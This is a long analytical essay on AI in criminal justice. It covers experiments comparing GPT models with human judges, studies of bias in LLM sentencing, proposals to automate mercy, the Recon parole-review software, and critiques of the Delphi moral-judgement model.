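One can argue that the judges erred, because an appeal against conviction is about what the defendant did. A judge who would convict a hateful man but clear a regretful one for the same act is treating like cases differently. The defendants' nationalities differed too, so part of the gap may come from feelings about Serbs and Croats. More evidence of error comes from the prison terms that each of the 299 judges set after the appeal. The instructions gave an example of 10, 25 or 40 years, which a computer had picked at random. Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues estimate that this meaningless number had more influence than the precedent did.

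Posner and Saran lean towards seeing the human judges' apparent weakness as wisdom. In a passage quoted in Norton and Rapoport's *Cyber-U* (2025), they call it a strength because human judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome. They add that GPT-4o decided like a law student, and that students are surely worse judges than professionals, a point Posner also made in his lecture.

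Most people would say no, but the inference is weak, because experience can make people better overall and still worse in some respects. Experienced drivers, for example, are better than learners on the whole but less likely to check their mirrors. Years on the bench teach a judge to run a trial and to tell when a witness is lying, but the experiment tested neither skill, and those years might also teach her bad habits.

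A better argument for the judges is that the law here was unsettled, so precedent alone could not decide the case and they had to consider what would follow from each reading. A judge might conclude that a broad definition of aiding and abetting would make a war criminal of every official who sends supplies to an ally. That reasoning is valuable, but it applies to both defendants, because a definition that clears the regretful man also clears the hateful one. It therefore cannot explain the 45-point gap between the rates at which judges reversed the two men's convictions.

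For this appeal, the charge of fallibility fits the evidence better. Posner and Saran may still be right about judging in general, because a rule sometimes produces an outrageous result and it is useful to have someone who can notice. Neither of their cases contains such a rule, so neither tests whether GPT-4o and GPT-5 would apply one anyway.

Judges who dislike what the law requires can also respond openly. Cynthia Norton, the chief judge of a federal bankruptcy court in Missouri and co-author of *Cyber-U*, says that if the law compels a bad precedent, "I will hold my nose and do it". She may add a footnote urging the higher court to reconsider, or warn the lawyers beforehand that they would do better to settle. She can do this without interpreting the law differently for a likeable party, but she has to notice that the result is bad, and GPT-4o's formalism gives no reason to expect that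 from a model.

These are also laboratory results. Holste and Spamann (2025), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, argue that only realistic experiments with real judges are likely to produce results that hold for actual courts. The war crimes appeal largely meets that standard, and a few judges even expressed reservations about deciding so grave a case in under an hour. But the judges worked alone, without a hearing, and their decisions sent nobody to prison.

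### Models and irrelevant facts

GPT-4o ignored one irrelevant fact in one case, but other experiments suggest that some irrelevant facts do affect models' judgments. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested five models from 2025 on short invented cases, usually ten times per version. The study is small, and Liu was at a high school in New Jersey, but it is useful because the models had to choose punishments as well as verdicts.

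One test looked for the "virtuous victim" effect, people's tendency to think better of someone's character because another person has wronged her. In one version of the story, a student lends a classmate her iPad and gets it back, and in the other, the classmate breaks it. The student behaves the same way in both, yet people rate her character about half a point higher on a nine-point scale when she is a victim. DeepSeek V3.1's ratings rose by the same amount as people's, and the other four models' ratings rose more, by up to 1.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This effect could matter at sentencing, as it may have when Judge Lang heard about Christopher Pelkey's good character.

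In another test, a small sentencing experiment, models had to give a verdict and a sentence for someone who had systematically stolen from patients. Only the thief's job varied between versions of the case. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answers, and the other models' average sentences were as follows.

| Model | Receptionist | Doctor |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | 3.05 years | 3.21 years |
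| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | 3.40 years | 3.35 years |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.08 years | 3.14 years |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.94 years | 3.67 years |

Liu treats any difference between the columns as bias, and notes that people give the high-status thief about eight months more. This is debatable, because patients trust a doctor more than a receptionist, so a retributivist could think the doctor's theft worse. The differences down the columns are harder to defend. Gemini gives the receptionist nearly twice as long a sentence as DeepSeek does, a bigger gap than the change of job produced in any model. A court that chose between these products would also be choosing how severe its sentences were, probably without knowing it.

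In some tests the models did better than people. When Liu changed an expert witness's university from Ohio State to Yale in a death penalty case, the models' ratings of how likely a death sentence was moved by at most 0.6 points out of ten, compared with 1.5 for human jurors. But the models' individual ratings ranged from three to nine even when nothing in the case had changed.

That is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's perfect consistency, or with *Generative Gap Filling* (2026). *Generative Gap Filling*, which concerns contracts, found that people disagree with one another far more than models do, even models from different families. The difference in tasks may explain much of the contrast. A model deciding which law applies or how to interpret a contract can draw on established rules and usage, but one deciding how many years a thief deserves, without a guideline, has no given scale to work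 from. Models might become more consistent if a court supplied a scale, but the court would then have answered the hardest part of the question itself.

### Why sympathy is not mercy

The war crimes appeal experiment cannot support the conclusion that human judges are capable of mercy or that GPT-4o is incapable of it.

Only the guilty can be shown mercy. A judge who reverses a conviction is declaring that the defendant did not commit the crime, so there is no deserved punishment to spare him. If she thinks he is guilty but clears him because she likes him, she has answered a legal question falsely, and her answer may become a precedent for people she would like much less.

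A judge can also feel sympathy for the wrong person. Suppose the burglar who nurses his dying mother is rude in court, while another burglar, who looks after nobody, is charming. A judge who goes by sympathy may well spare the charming man and jail the rude one. Another judge might dislike the rude man and still give him six months instead of twelve, because she doesn't want his mother to die while he is in prison. The second judge is the merciful one, but an experiment that varied only how likeable the burglar was would find that sympathy had no effect on her.

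GPT-4o's disregard for the defendant's character is therefore compatible with mercy, though mercy may have other requirements. Greater leniency towards the regretful man would not have been evidence of mercy either.

GPT-4o's stated reason for ignoring sympathy was correct for an appeal against conviction, but it would be wrong at sentencing, where a court may take a defendant's regret into account. Posner and Saran's two studies cover an appeal and a civil claim, so they don't show whether GPT-4o or GPT-5 would recognise the difference.

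A test of mercy would have to begin after the conviction. Researchers could tell a model that the guidelines recommend twelve months for a burglary, allow it to give a shorter sentence, and vary separately whether the burglar's mother is dying and whether he is polite. A model that responded to the mother's illness and not to his manners would at least have identified the right fact. Researchers would also need to give human judges the same case, since the war crimes appeal gives little reason to assume that most of them would pass. Finally, they would need to check the model's sentences for burglars without a dying mother, to see whether it had made an exception for one man or become more lenient with everyone.

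## A proposal to write mercy into a sentencing algorithm

Suppose again that the burglar deserves twelve months and a judge gives him six because his mother is dying. If he deserved twelve, she has given him less than justice requires. If his mother's illness means he deserved only six, she has sentenced him correctly but hasn't shown him mercy. Developers who want to build mercy into a sentencing program face this puzzle early, because they need to know what would count as getting mercy right.

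### Can a just judge be merciful?

In the *Proslogion*, the eleventh-century theologian Anselm of Canterbury asked how a perfectly just God can spare people who deserve punishment. He answered that God is just in punishing the wicked, because they deserve it, and also just in sparing them, because mercy befits his own goodness. This answer is little help to a judge, because it depends on a perfect goodness that judges don't have.

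In 1988, the American philosopher Jeffrie Murphy used the puzzle to argue against mercy by judges. Someone who has lent a friend $1,000 may cancel the debt out of pity, because the money is hers. But other people have entrusted a judge with upholding the law, and feeling sorry for a burglar doesn't release her from that duty. If the burglar's circumstances make him less blameworthy, justice already requires her to take them into account. The law review article *Mercy in Context* quotes Murphy's description of mercy as "a vice—a product of morally dangerous sentimentality". It also cites the legal scholar Dan Markel, who objects that mercy is unfair to both victim and offender.

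In *Equity and Mercy*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (1993) drew on the Roman Stoic Seneca and on the experience of reading novels to give a different picture of the merciful judge. This judge follows an offender's life as a reader follows a character's, and tries to understand how it looked to him. The judge still concludes that he did wrong and deserves some punishment. But she has seen how hardship and other people's cruelty shaped his choices, and she knows that she might have done no better in his place, so she chooses a milder sentence than she could justly have imposed. Her leniency comes from knowing a great deal about him, so "sentimentality" describes it poorly.

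Murphy could reply that anything in the life story that lessens the burglar's blame is a matter of justice, not mercy, and that the judge should ignore the rest. This reply works against some of Nussbaum's cases, since a man whose stepfather gave him heroin at fourteen is arguably less to blame for stealing to pay for it. But if desert sets only a maximum sentence, close attention to the man's life can still give the judge a reason to go below it.

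Philosophers still disagree about whether mercy belongs in sentencing, and a state that automated mercy would have to take a side. Ransome (2008) argues in *Above the Sceptred Sway* that several attempts to reconcile mercy with justice fail, and that mercy is a virtue mainly outside the law. Menashe (2021) argues in *Should We Be Merciful to the Merciless* that mercy is a legitimate consideration in sentencing, separate from justice.

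### Rules for one kind of mercy, past cases for another

In *The Compassionate Computer*, Dagan and Baron (2023) ask how a sentencing algorithm could include mercy. They say scholars have largely neglected the question, which is unsurprising because compassion and calculation seem so opposed. They call their own answer preliminary.

They distinguish "justice mercy" from "pure mercy". Justice mercy can reduce a sentence for reasons connected with proportionality, for example because prison would be unusually harsh for this offender. Pure mercy departs from justice and is unpredictable. They also distinguish deductive algorithms, which apply rules written by people, from inductive ones, which find patterns in past cases, as the Malaysian sentencing tool does. They argue that a deductive algorithm can handle justice mercy if it is only a calculation about proportionality, and that pure mercy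 must come mainly from an inductive algorithm.

Justice mercy of this kind is part of proportionality, and a retributivist could accept it without believing in mercy. Much official clemency is similar. The paper *Mercy* describes how President Obama cut a drug offender's sentence in 2015 to the 16 years she had already served. He explained that the punishment didn't fit the crime, which means he was correcting a sentence he thought was too long from the start.

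### A rule for a gravely ill prisoner

An invented example shows how a deductive algorithm might work. A man's crime deserves 48 months in prison, but he is gravely ill, and the legislature has decided that each month is 1.5 times as burdensome for someone in his condition. The algorithm divides 48 by 1.5 to get a sentence of 32 months. If the legislature's figure is right, 32 months will burden him as much as 48 would burden a healthy man.

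The hard part is choosing the weight. He would serve 40 months at a weight of 1.2 and 24 months at a weight of 2. Doctors can describe his illness, but they can't measure how much harder a month in prison is for him, so somebody has to choose the number, just as somebody in Virginia chose 13 points for being under 30.

The formula can also lengthen sentences. A man who has been sleeping in doorways might find prison easier than most people do, and a weight of 0.8 would turn his 48 months into 60. No judge would call that mercy, but a program designed only to equalise suffering would have to increase some sentences as well as reduce others. The formula would also favour a banker who has never shared a bedroom over a man who grew up in children's homes. The legislature could forbid weights below one, but it would then need a reason other than equal suffering, and the obvious one is mercy.

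A short list of serious circumstances avoids most of these problems, and American federal law already has one. *When Mercy Discriminates*, an essay from a *Texas Law Review* symposium on mercy, lists the grounds on which a judge may grant a federal prisoner "compassionate release". They include certain medical conditions, being 65 or over with failing health, and being the only person available to care for a child, spouse or parent. If the burglar were a federal prisoner and his mother had nobody else to care for her, he would be eligible. A program could check many of these grounds from official records. This half of Dagan and Baron's proposal is therefore less radical than it sounds, although a federal judge still decides whether to release an eligible prisoner.

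### Thirty petitions in two hundred

Suppose that 200 prisoners have petitioned for early release. Their crimes and sentences were similar, each had a sick parent at home, and past governors granted 30 of the petitions. (These figures are also invented.) A model trained on these cases would forecast a 15 per cent chance of release for the next such prisoner, but someone would still have to decide what to do with that forecast.

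If 200 more petitions arrive, the state could release everyone whose chance is above 50 per cent, but nobody would qualify. It could instead hold a lottery for 30 places, or have the model rank the prisoners by finer details in their petitions and release the top 30. The table compares the results with the choices of a human governor who would also have released 30 people, assuming that 18 of those people are in the model's top 30.

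| Policy | Released | Also chosen by the governor | Decisions matching the governor's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 | 85% |
| Lottery | 30 | 4 or 5 on average | about 75% |
| Ranking | 30 | 18 | 88% |

A developer who judged the system by how often it matched past decisions would prefer refusing everyone to holding a lottery, although refusing everyone would abolish mercy. Even the ranking would score higher than refusing everyone only if it found more than half of the governor's 30.

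The lottery is unpredictable and gives everyone an equal chance. If mercy is undeserved, the losers cannot complain that they deserved to win. But the winners would go free because of a random draw, and mercy involves concern for the person who receives it.

Ranking is more promising if the 30 successful prisoners had something in common, perhaps that their parents were closer to death. The model could find that pattern, but a careful reader of the files could also find it and write it down as a rule. If the 30 had nothing in common except that they happened to move a governor on a particular afternoon, the model would have no pattern to learn.

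The main weakness in Dagan and Baron's pairing is that they describe pure mercy as unpredictable and then assign it to a kind of algorithm that works by prediction. The best defence is that merciful people may follow patterns they can't put into words, much as we recognise a friend's walk without being able to describe it. A model might learn such a pattern from thousands of decisions, but it would also learn any other pattern in them.

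### Whom past mercy has favoured

The legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis wrote that "the power to be lenient is the power to discriminate", and the record of American clemency supports his claim. According to *When Mercy Discriminates*, President George W. Bush pardoned 189 people, and all but 13 were white. All 34 drug offenders he pardoned were white. Governor Haley Barbour of Mississippi granted clemency to 221 people, 31 per cent of whom were black, although black people made up about 65 per cent of the state's prisoners.

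Comparisons with the prison population can mislead because people who apply for clemency may differ from prisoners in general, and the essay acknowledges that better data on applicants would help. But a study of 39 states also found that non-white applicants were far less likely to succeed. On death row, however, studies of the period since 1972 have not found that white prisoners are more likely to have their sentences commuted, and one found that prisoners from minorities had about twice the odds. This may be because discrimination at trial put them on death row for murders that were, on average, less serious.

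A model trained on the ordinary petitions would learn to favour white applicants, even if race were deleted from the data. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, studied presidential pardons from 2001 to 2012 and found that steady work, charitable activity and help from a lawyer were among the factors that might account for the racial gap. A model would use those factors to predict who got a pardon, so white applicants would still benefit from them.

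Defenders of the proposal can answer that human mercy has the same fault, and that abolishing mercy doesn't cure it. Many American legislatures tried something similar in the 1980s and 1990s by passing mandatory minimum sentences, partly in the hope of treating black and white defendants alike. But prosecutors still decided whom to charge with crimes that carried a minimum. In one study, the odds of such a charge were 1.75 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. Discretion had moved from judges to prosecutors, and sentences had become harsher.

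Broad written categories have done better. Obama's clemency initiative focused on people who had served at least ten years and would have received a shorter sentence under current law, and his administration recruited lawyers to prepare petitions for free. Black people made up 70.9 per cent of those he released, compared with 38 per cent of federal prisoners by one count a few years later, but they were also the great majority of those convicted under the crack cocaine laws whose harshness the initiative set out to correct. In federal compassionate release, the success rate differed by only 2.2 per cent between racial groups.

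These results favour the deductive half of Dagan and Baron's scheme. A model trained on Obama's decisions might well have learned his categories, but his officials had already written them down. Categories don't remove every inequality. Under the same law, judges in one federal circuit, a group of neighbouring states, granted 47.5 per cent of requests for compassionate release in the 2020 fiscal year, while judges in another granted 13.7 per cent. A single program would treat those prisoners alike, but its makers would choose how generous it was.

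### Whether predictable mercy becomes a right

UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of a talk, says that mercy is by definition undeserved and that legal rules can't fully explain it. The talk concluded that even if machines made legal outcomes more just, mercy would be much harder to automate.

Once everyone knows that the program cuts the gravely ill prisoner's sentence from 48 months to 32, the next man with the same illness can demand the same reduction. A court that refused would be treating him unfairly. He would have a right to the reduction, so granting it would not be mercy.

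Although that is a loss for mercy, he is probably better off. Connecticut's pardons board relaxed its policy on shortening sentences in 2021, and commutations rose sharply. After Republican legislators protested, the Democratic governor replaced the head of the board. The new head demanded "exceptional and compelling circumstances", and the board then granted very few commutations. A prisoner who had been preparing his application had been promised nothing, so a statutory right would have protected him better than the board's kindness did.

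Turning one reason for mercy into a right also leaves judges free to show mercy for other reasons. If every burglar with a dying mother gets six months off, a judge can still show mercy to one whose daughter has stopped speaking since his arrest. But if sentencing were fully delegated to the algorithm, mercy would be limited to the reasons already written into it, and nobody in the courtroom could add another.

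### Mercy that costs nothing

As governor of Arkansas, Mike Huckabee shortened the sentence of a man who later killed four police officers, and the decision hurt him when he ran for president. Officials who grant clemency usually take this kind of risk, since they gain little if a released prisoner obeys the law and may lose their careers if he commits another crime. A program has no career to lose, so if mercy means giving something up or taking a risk for another person, no program can show it.

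I doubt that risk is essential.

 

Barbour granted most of his clemency as he left office, when voters could no longer remove him, and he said that he tried hard to be forgiving. If he meant it, he showed mercy, although he faced little beyond criticism for it. Political risk is better understood as evidence that an official is sincere, and it also helps explain why clemency is so scarce. After a prisoner released by a 4–1 vote of Pennsylvania's clemency board committed several violent crimes, the state changed its constitution to require a unanimous vote before a life sentence could be commuted. A program would not face elections, so it might recommend release more often, but the politicians who controlled it would still fear losing office and could adjust it.

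Concern for the prisoner is harder to do without. GPT-4o dismissed sympathetic facts even when Posner and Saran told it to consider them, but developers could probably train a model to give them weight. The model might then give the same sentences as a merciful judge without having any concern for the prisoner. Those sentences would be lenient rather than merciful, unless the concern came from the legislators who set up the system, and they have never heard of him.

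A prisoner may not care why he is released. If the burglar gets home before his mother dies, he has what he most needed. The Michigan woman was glad to have her record cleared, even though a program did it.

People may care more about who refuses them than about who releases them. *The Recon Approach* (Bell, Hong and colleagues, 2021) quotes a man whose probation terms depended on an algorithm: "I can't explain my situation to a computer." He wanted someone to listen to him, which is different from wanting pity. A person could consistently accept release from any source and still insist that a human hear their case before saying no.

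### Software that finds cases for people to reconsider

Bell and colleagues, a legal scholar and three computer scientists, propose a way to use software while leaving the decision to people. Their project, Recon, began at Stanford and studies California parole hearings for prisoners serving life sentences who are eligible for release.

Under state law, the parole board must "normally" release such prisoners and may refuse only those who pose an unreasonable risk to public safety. In 2019 the board scheduled 6,061 hearings and granted parole in fewer than one in five. Prisoners refused parole usually wait three to fifteen years for another hearing. The governor's staff review every release but only a small fraction of refusals, so a mistaken release is much more likely to be discovered than a mistaken refusal.

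Recon has two parts. In "reconnaissance", software extracts facts from the hearing transcripts, such as the crime, the years served and the prisoner's disciplinary record, and researchers use them to work out what influences the board. In "reconsideration", software looks for refusals that don't fit the usual pattern. Suppose the board releases 90 per cent of prisoners who have served over 25 years, completed more than 15 rehabilitation programmes and kept a clean record for five years. The software would list the other 10 per cent, and a person would read each transcript to see whether the board had a good reason for refusing release.

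Bell and colleagues warn against using reconsideration by itself. If the board were biased against black prisoners, refusing them would look normal, and the software would be less likely to list them. Fewer black prisoners would then win a reversal, and the software would learn from those results to list even fewer. Reconnaissance is meant to expose such a bias first. The software could then check whether the expected decision would have been different if the prisoner had not been black.

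The team had to go to court for its data. According to Courthouse News, the lawsuit alleged that prison officials withheld records because they disagreed with a researcher's earlier findings of racial disparities. The researchers eventually obtained 35,105 transcripts from 2007 to 2019, about five million pages. Earlier studies of California hearings had covered at most 754, because someone had to read each transcript.

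In *Project Recon*, Hong (2023) analysed the 34,993 hearings with a known outcome. People had recorded 55 facts by hand about each of 688 hearings, and the software could reliably extract 18 of those facts from the whole collection. After accounting for differences between cases, Hong found that the outcome still depended heavily on which commissioner presided. Whether the prisoner had a private lawyer and whether a district attorney attended also predicted the outcome. Racial disparities affected the quality of prisoners' lawyers and how much of a voice prisoners had in the hearing.

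These are statistical associations. District attorneys may attend the hearings of the prisoners who worry them most, and a prisoner whose family can pay a lawyer may also have a better home to go to. The software also makes extraction errors. In one check of 106 transcripts, it got the prisoner's level of education right in 89. It recorded one man as having finished high school when he had been a single credit short. Even so, *Promoting Equity in the Parole Hearing Process* (2023), a report by the Legislative Analyst's Office to California's legislature, also warned that two otherwise identical prisoners might get different results because only one could obtain a private attorney.

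Software can also list prisoners who seem safe to release. Laqueur and Copus trained a model on data from 4,168 people who left New York prisons on parole between 2012 and 2015. They estimated that the parole board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the arrest rate, while also eliminating racial disparities in release. The estimate depends on how well the model's predictions apply to prisoners who were not released, since nobody can observe what they would have done. Like Virginia's risk score, such a list would be based only on the risk of future crime. Bell and colleagues defend human discretion partly because punishment serves several purposes that nobody has reduced to one number.

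A governor could instead use Obama's categories and ask for a list of everyone who has served ten years and would get a shorter sentence today. Prisoners would come to her attention without having a lawyer or even thinking to apply. The software would do the search for her staff, but she would still decide whom to release and be accountable for releasing them.

Such lists are better at finding injustice than at finding candidates for mercy. Recon looks for people who were refused what similar people received, but a strong reason for mercy may make a prisoner unlike anyone else. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that their software can't detect a fact it wasn't designed to extract and will tend to neglect facts that matter in very few cases. They also propose periodically comparing its list with a random sample of refusals, to check that the software finds more mistakes than chance does. A prisoner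 with an unusual reason for mercy might be more likely to get a second reading through the random sample than through the software's list.

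## Delphi, a model trained on people's moral judgements

Developers who don't want to choose a sentencing program's values themselves could ask the public what is right and train a model on the answers. In 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, and the University of Washington trained a model called Delphi on people's moral judgements of everyday conduct. They didn't ask about prison terms, but anyone training an artificial judge on public opinion would face the same choices.

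### How Delphi works

A user types in a short description of an act, and Delphi returns a brief verdict. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), Delphi rated "helping a friend" good and "helping a friend spread fake news" bad. Extra details could change the verdict. Delphi rated killing a bear as wrong, killing it to save a child as okay, and killing it to please a child as wrong.

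The researchers trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements they assembled from existing datasets. Most of it came from Social Chemistry, for which paid online workers had written and judged rules of thumb about everyday situations. The researchers started with a language model that already handled common-sense questions and adjusted it until it could reproduce the workers' judgements.

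Delphi's creators took the idea from John Rawls, who suggested in 1951 that a philosopher could collect people's judgements about many cases and look for the principles behind them. But Rawls wanted judgements from competent people who had thought carefully and had nothing to gain, and researchers can't easily check whether anonymous online workers meet those conditions.

### What an accuracy of 92.8 per cent means

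Four years later, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) published a peer-reviewed account, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They report that Delphi was right on 92.8 per cent of examples it had not seen in training. With no examples in their prompts, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 60.2 per cent and GPT-4 79.5 per cent. With some examples, GPT-3 reached 82.8 per cent, so part of Delphi's lead came from practice on the same kind of question.

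The researchers showed 1,000 test answers to online workers, three for each answer, and counted an answer as right if the majority found it plausible. If most workers shared a prejudice, a model would score better by repeating it. A sentencing model with the same accuracy would be good at predicting which sentences such workers would accept for a burglar. That is worth knowing, but the accuracy score wouldn't measure what a retributivist wants to know, which is what sentence the burglar deserves.

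### What the public found

Delphi's public website received more than four million queries. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children and objected only at $15 billion. Visitors also found it easy to get racist, sexist and pro-genocide verdicts. Within days the website carried a disclaimer, and soon afterwards users had to accept conditions before asking anything.

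Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that the researchers admitted Delphi also struggled to judge acts that might be unlawful. They wrote that being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light, but that people might overlook it in an emergency, or overlook a theft by someone with hungry children. "It's okay" could mean that the children's hunger excuses the theft, makes the thief less to blame or is a reason for mercy, and a criminal court would have to decide which.

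The researchers then tested Delphi for bias by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people. This produced statements such as "poor people have the right to own property", and they counted each one Delphi disagreed with as an error. Delphi made errors on 1.3 per cent of statements overall, but on 6.1 per cent of those about groups defined by wealth or class, including poor and homeless people. Many defendants in criminal courts are poor, so the overall rate would understate how often Delphi makes such errors about them.

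### Where somebody's values enter

Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on examples partly to rely less on their own moral views, though they concede that some choices still had to depend on those views. Those choices would matter a great deal in a system that punished people.

Delphi's developers began by choosing situations from existing datasets. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, found that all these datasets drew at least partly on the website Reddit, and several relied heavily on a forum where people describe their quarrels and ask whether they behaved badly. As a result, the Norm Bank, Delphi's training data, contains many situations about roommates, former partners and weddings. It includes a roommate who denied stealing some shoes, and the question of forgiving people for their past. If the owner of the shoes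 forgives the roommate, that may settle the matter, but a victim's forgiveness would not settle a burglary, because a burglar must also answer to the public. A model that had learned about theft from disputes between roommates could easily miss this difference.

The choice of annotators, the people who supply the judgements, can reverse a majority verdict even if nobody changes their mind. Delphi's annotators were mostly educated white Americans. Suppose that 60 per cent of homeowners and 30 per cent of tenants would send the burglar from the earlier example to prison. A panel of 80 homeowners and 20 tenants would then cast 54 votes for prison, while a panel with 50 of each would cast 45.

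The Norm Bank labels acts as good, bad or "discretionary", meaning that the person may decide either way. For one measure of accuracy, the researchers combined "good" with "discretionary", which is reasonable for table manners but unhelpful for mercy. If a judge gives the burglar six months instead of twelve because his mother is dying, some people will think she ought to do so and others only that she may. A model that confused the two would score no worse on that measure.

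The labels also give little idea of how serious a wrong is. Delphi's verdict was "it's rude" for mowing the lawn with a mower stolen from a neighbour, and "it's bad" for driving a friend to the airport in a stolen car. Someone would still have to decide how long a sentence "bad" should carry. Some of the wording came from a list of phrases the researchers wrote for a dataset that recorded only whether an act was acceptable.

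The wording of a question can also change the answer. When the researchers wrote that people "should have" each right instead of "have" it, Delphi's error rate fell from 1.3 to 0.2 per cent. An official who asked such a model whether poor burglars *get* the same sentences as rich ones might receive a description of an unfair system and mistake it for a moral judgement.

Disagreement among annotators is a harder problem. In training, a model like Delphi incurs a penalty of −log p(*j* | *s*) for each example, where *p* is the probability it gave to the judgement *j* that a worker made about situation *s*. If 60 workers out of 100 would jail the burglar and 40 would not, the total penalty is smallest when the model gives prison a probability of 0.6, so the model's probabilities still reflect the disagreement. But if the program reports only its most probable answer, it will recommend prison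 for all of a thousand burglars like him, whereas judges divided in the same way as the workers would jail about 600. Other ways of combining conflicting views would give the minority more influence.

To make a corrected version called Delphi+, the researchers picked 78,131 queries from Delphi's public website, most of them about gender, race or other identities. They showed workers Delphi's answers and asked them to correct any they thought wrong. When workers disagreed, the researchers kept the conflicting answers in the training data, although users still saw a single verdict. Errors on the human rights test fell from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent overall, and from 6.1 to 2.0 per cent for groups defined by wealth or class, but rose from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent for religious groups. The workers may have been too ready to accept the answers they were shown, much as an arbitrary number influenced the judges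 in the war crimes experiment.

Another version, Delphi-Hybrid, adds ten moral principles based on the work of the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as not killing and not causing pain. It breaks a description into parts and collects verdicts on them from Delphi and from the principles. It then discards verdicts that contradict the others and takes a majority vote. The researchers gave Delphi's verdict on the whole description three times the weight of a verdict from a principle. Delphi-Hybrid did better than Delphi on difficult queries from the public, including some about genocide, and slightly worse on the Norm Bank.

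Prison causes pain, so a system with these principles would have a reason to reject every prison sentence unless its designers added a principle about when punishment is justified. They would then have to choose among desert, deterrence and other theories of punishment, a choice that polling the public was supposed to let them avoid.

I think the researchers were right to correct Delphi's answers about poor people.

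Workers again supplied the new answers, but the researchers chose the queries and used the Universal Declaration to check whether the bias had fallen. They present this as a step towards the approach Rawls argued for in 1971, in which moral theory must "work from both ends", with principles correcting popular judgements as well as the reverse. This approach requires someone to decide which judgements need correcting, and the researchers did so here.

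### Can a poll justify a punishment?

Talat and colleagues object to the whole project, however accurate the model. An early version of their argument appeared as *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). They start by distinguishing between describing what people think is wrong, as a survey does, and judging that something is wrong. Delphi's makers presented it as a descriptive model, but its output, "it's wrong", is a judgement. A survey can usefully report that people disagree about whether to jail a burglar, but a system that has to issue a verdict cannot both jail him and release him.

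Talat and colleagues argue that there is no independent way to check an average of moral judgements. When visitors to a fair guessed the weight of an ox, by contrast, weighing the ox showed that their average guess was very close. Majorities in parts of Europe are prejudiced against Roma people, for example, and a model trained there could learn the prejudice as morality. Earlier majorities accepted slavery. People changed such views by arguing with one another, and a model that treats today's average as correct leaves no room for that argument. Talat and colleagues call this "populism without democracy". They add that nobody is clearly accountable for the verdicts, since the workers neither control the model nor know how anyone will use it.

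In their 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi predicts the judgements of particular American participants and does not prescribe moral truth. They say Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions, and that society should debate whether a better system ever could. They also cite research in law, anthropology and psychology that found important similarities between people's moral systems, and they hope machines could learn what people widely agree on.

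The first reply is a fair defence of Delphi as research, but a court that used such a system to sentence people would need a further reason to follow the majority of annotators. Democracies do let majorities settle moral questions, in elections and in some juries. But voters know that they are making a decision, can hear arguments first and can vote differently next time, whereas a worker who called it rude to mow the lawn with a stolen mower was not voting on how to punish burglars.

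The reply about agreement is more convincing, though less so for punishment than for wrongdoing. Nearly everyone agrees that murder and burglary are wrong. People also largely agree about which crimes are worse, as Paul Robinson and Robert Kurzban found in 2007 when they asked participants to rank 24 short descriptions by how much punishment each deserved. But a ranking doesn't settle whether a burglar should get six months or four years. A model trained on public opinion could help a legislature notice that its penalties for two crimes are in the wrong order, but it would have much less basis for setting how long either should be.

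Such a model would also be safer if it reported opinion instead of issuing verdicts. A judge who reads that 60 of 100 people surveyed would jail a burglar, rather than just "It's wrong," can see that people disagreed. She can ask who they were and what they knew about the burglar, and she can side with the other 40.

### Different countries, different views of lawbreakers

Even a worldwide survey would leave the problem of choosing whom to ask. In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues analysed about 40 million answers from people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors to their website saw a driverless car that could not stop in time and chose whom it should hit. In some versions, one group of pedestrians was crossing legally and the other was not, so the answers suggest how much protection people think someone loses by breaking a minor law.

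Overall, people preferred to spare those who were crossing legally, but the preference was stronger in rich countries with strong legal institutions, such as Finland and Japan, than in poorer countries with weaker ones, such as Nigeria and Pakistan. Awad and colleagues suggest that people in the poorer countries are more used to seeing others break rules and go unpunished. If so, a system trained on Finnish answers and used in Nigeria would be harsher on lawbreakers than Nigerians are, and the difference would have more to do with how well Finland's institutions work than with what a Nigerian offender did.

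The survey is a limited guide to punishment. Its respondents were volunteers, many of them young, college-educated men, and choosing whom a car should hit is very different from choosing a sentence. But it does show that people in different places answer the same question about lawbreakers differently.

### Whose views language models resemble

Today's chatbots acquire moral views less directly than Delphi did. They learn from large amounts of text, and companies then train them further to prefer some answers to others. In a 2025 study, Muhammad Ahmad and Kazuhiro Takemoto tested 52 language models on Moral Machine dilemmas. Among the openly available models, larger ones came closer to the average human answer, but newer versions were not consistently closer than older ones. Many models also put more weight on particular principles than people do.

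Models' moral judgements can also vary with the language of the question. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Zhijing Jin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models in more than 100 languages and found that how well they matched human preferences varied considerably between languages. If a court using such a model worked in several languages, the defendant's language might affect the verdict. The study did not test whether models favour people who obey the law, so it cannot show whether they are harsher on lawbreakers in some languages than in others.

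Models also have biases that do not clearly come from any population. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) compared several models with a representative sample of Americans and found that the models had a stronger bias towards doing nothing. Most also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could flip with the wording of the question. An official who asked such a model whether to release the burglar might get a "no", and get the same answer if she asked whether to keep him in prison. The researchers suspect that these biases come from the training that turns a language model into a chatbot, which would mean that nobody chose them as values.

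The models in these three studies date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may differ. But the gap between Gemini's and DeepSeek's sentences in Liu's experiment suggests that models from different companies still disagree. Even a model that perfectly matched average opinion would not represent the people who disagree with it.

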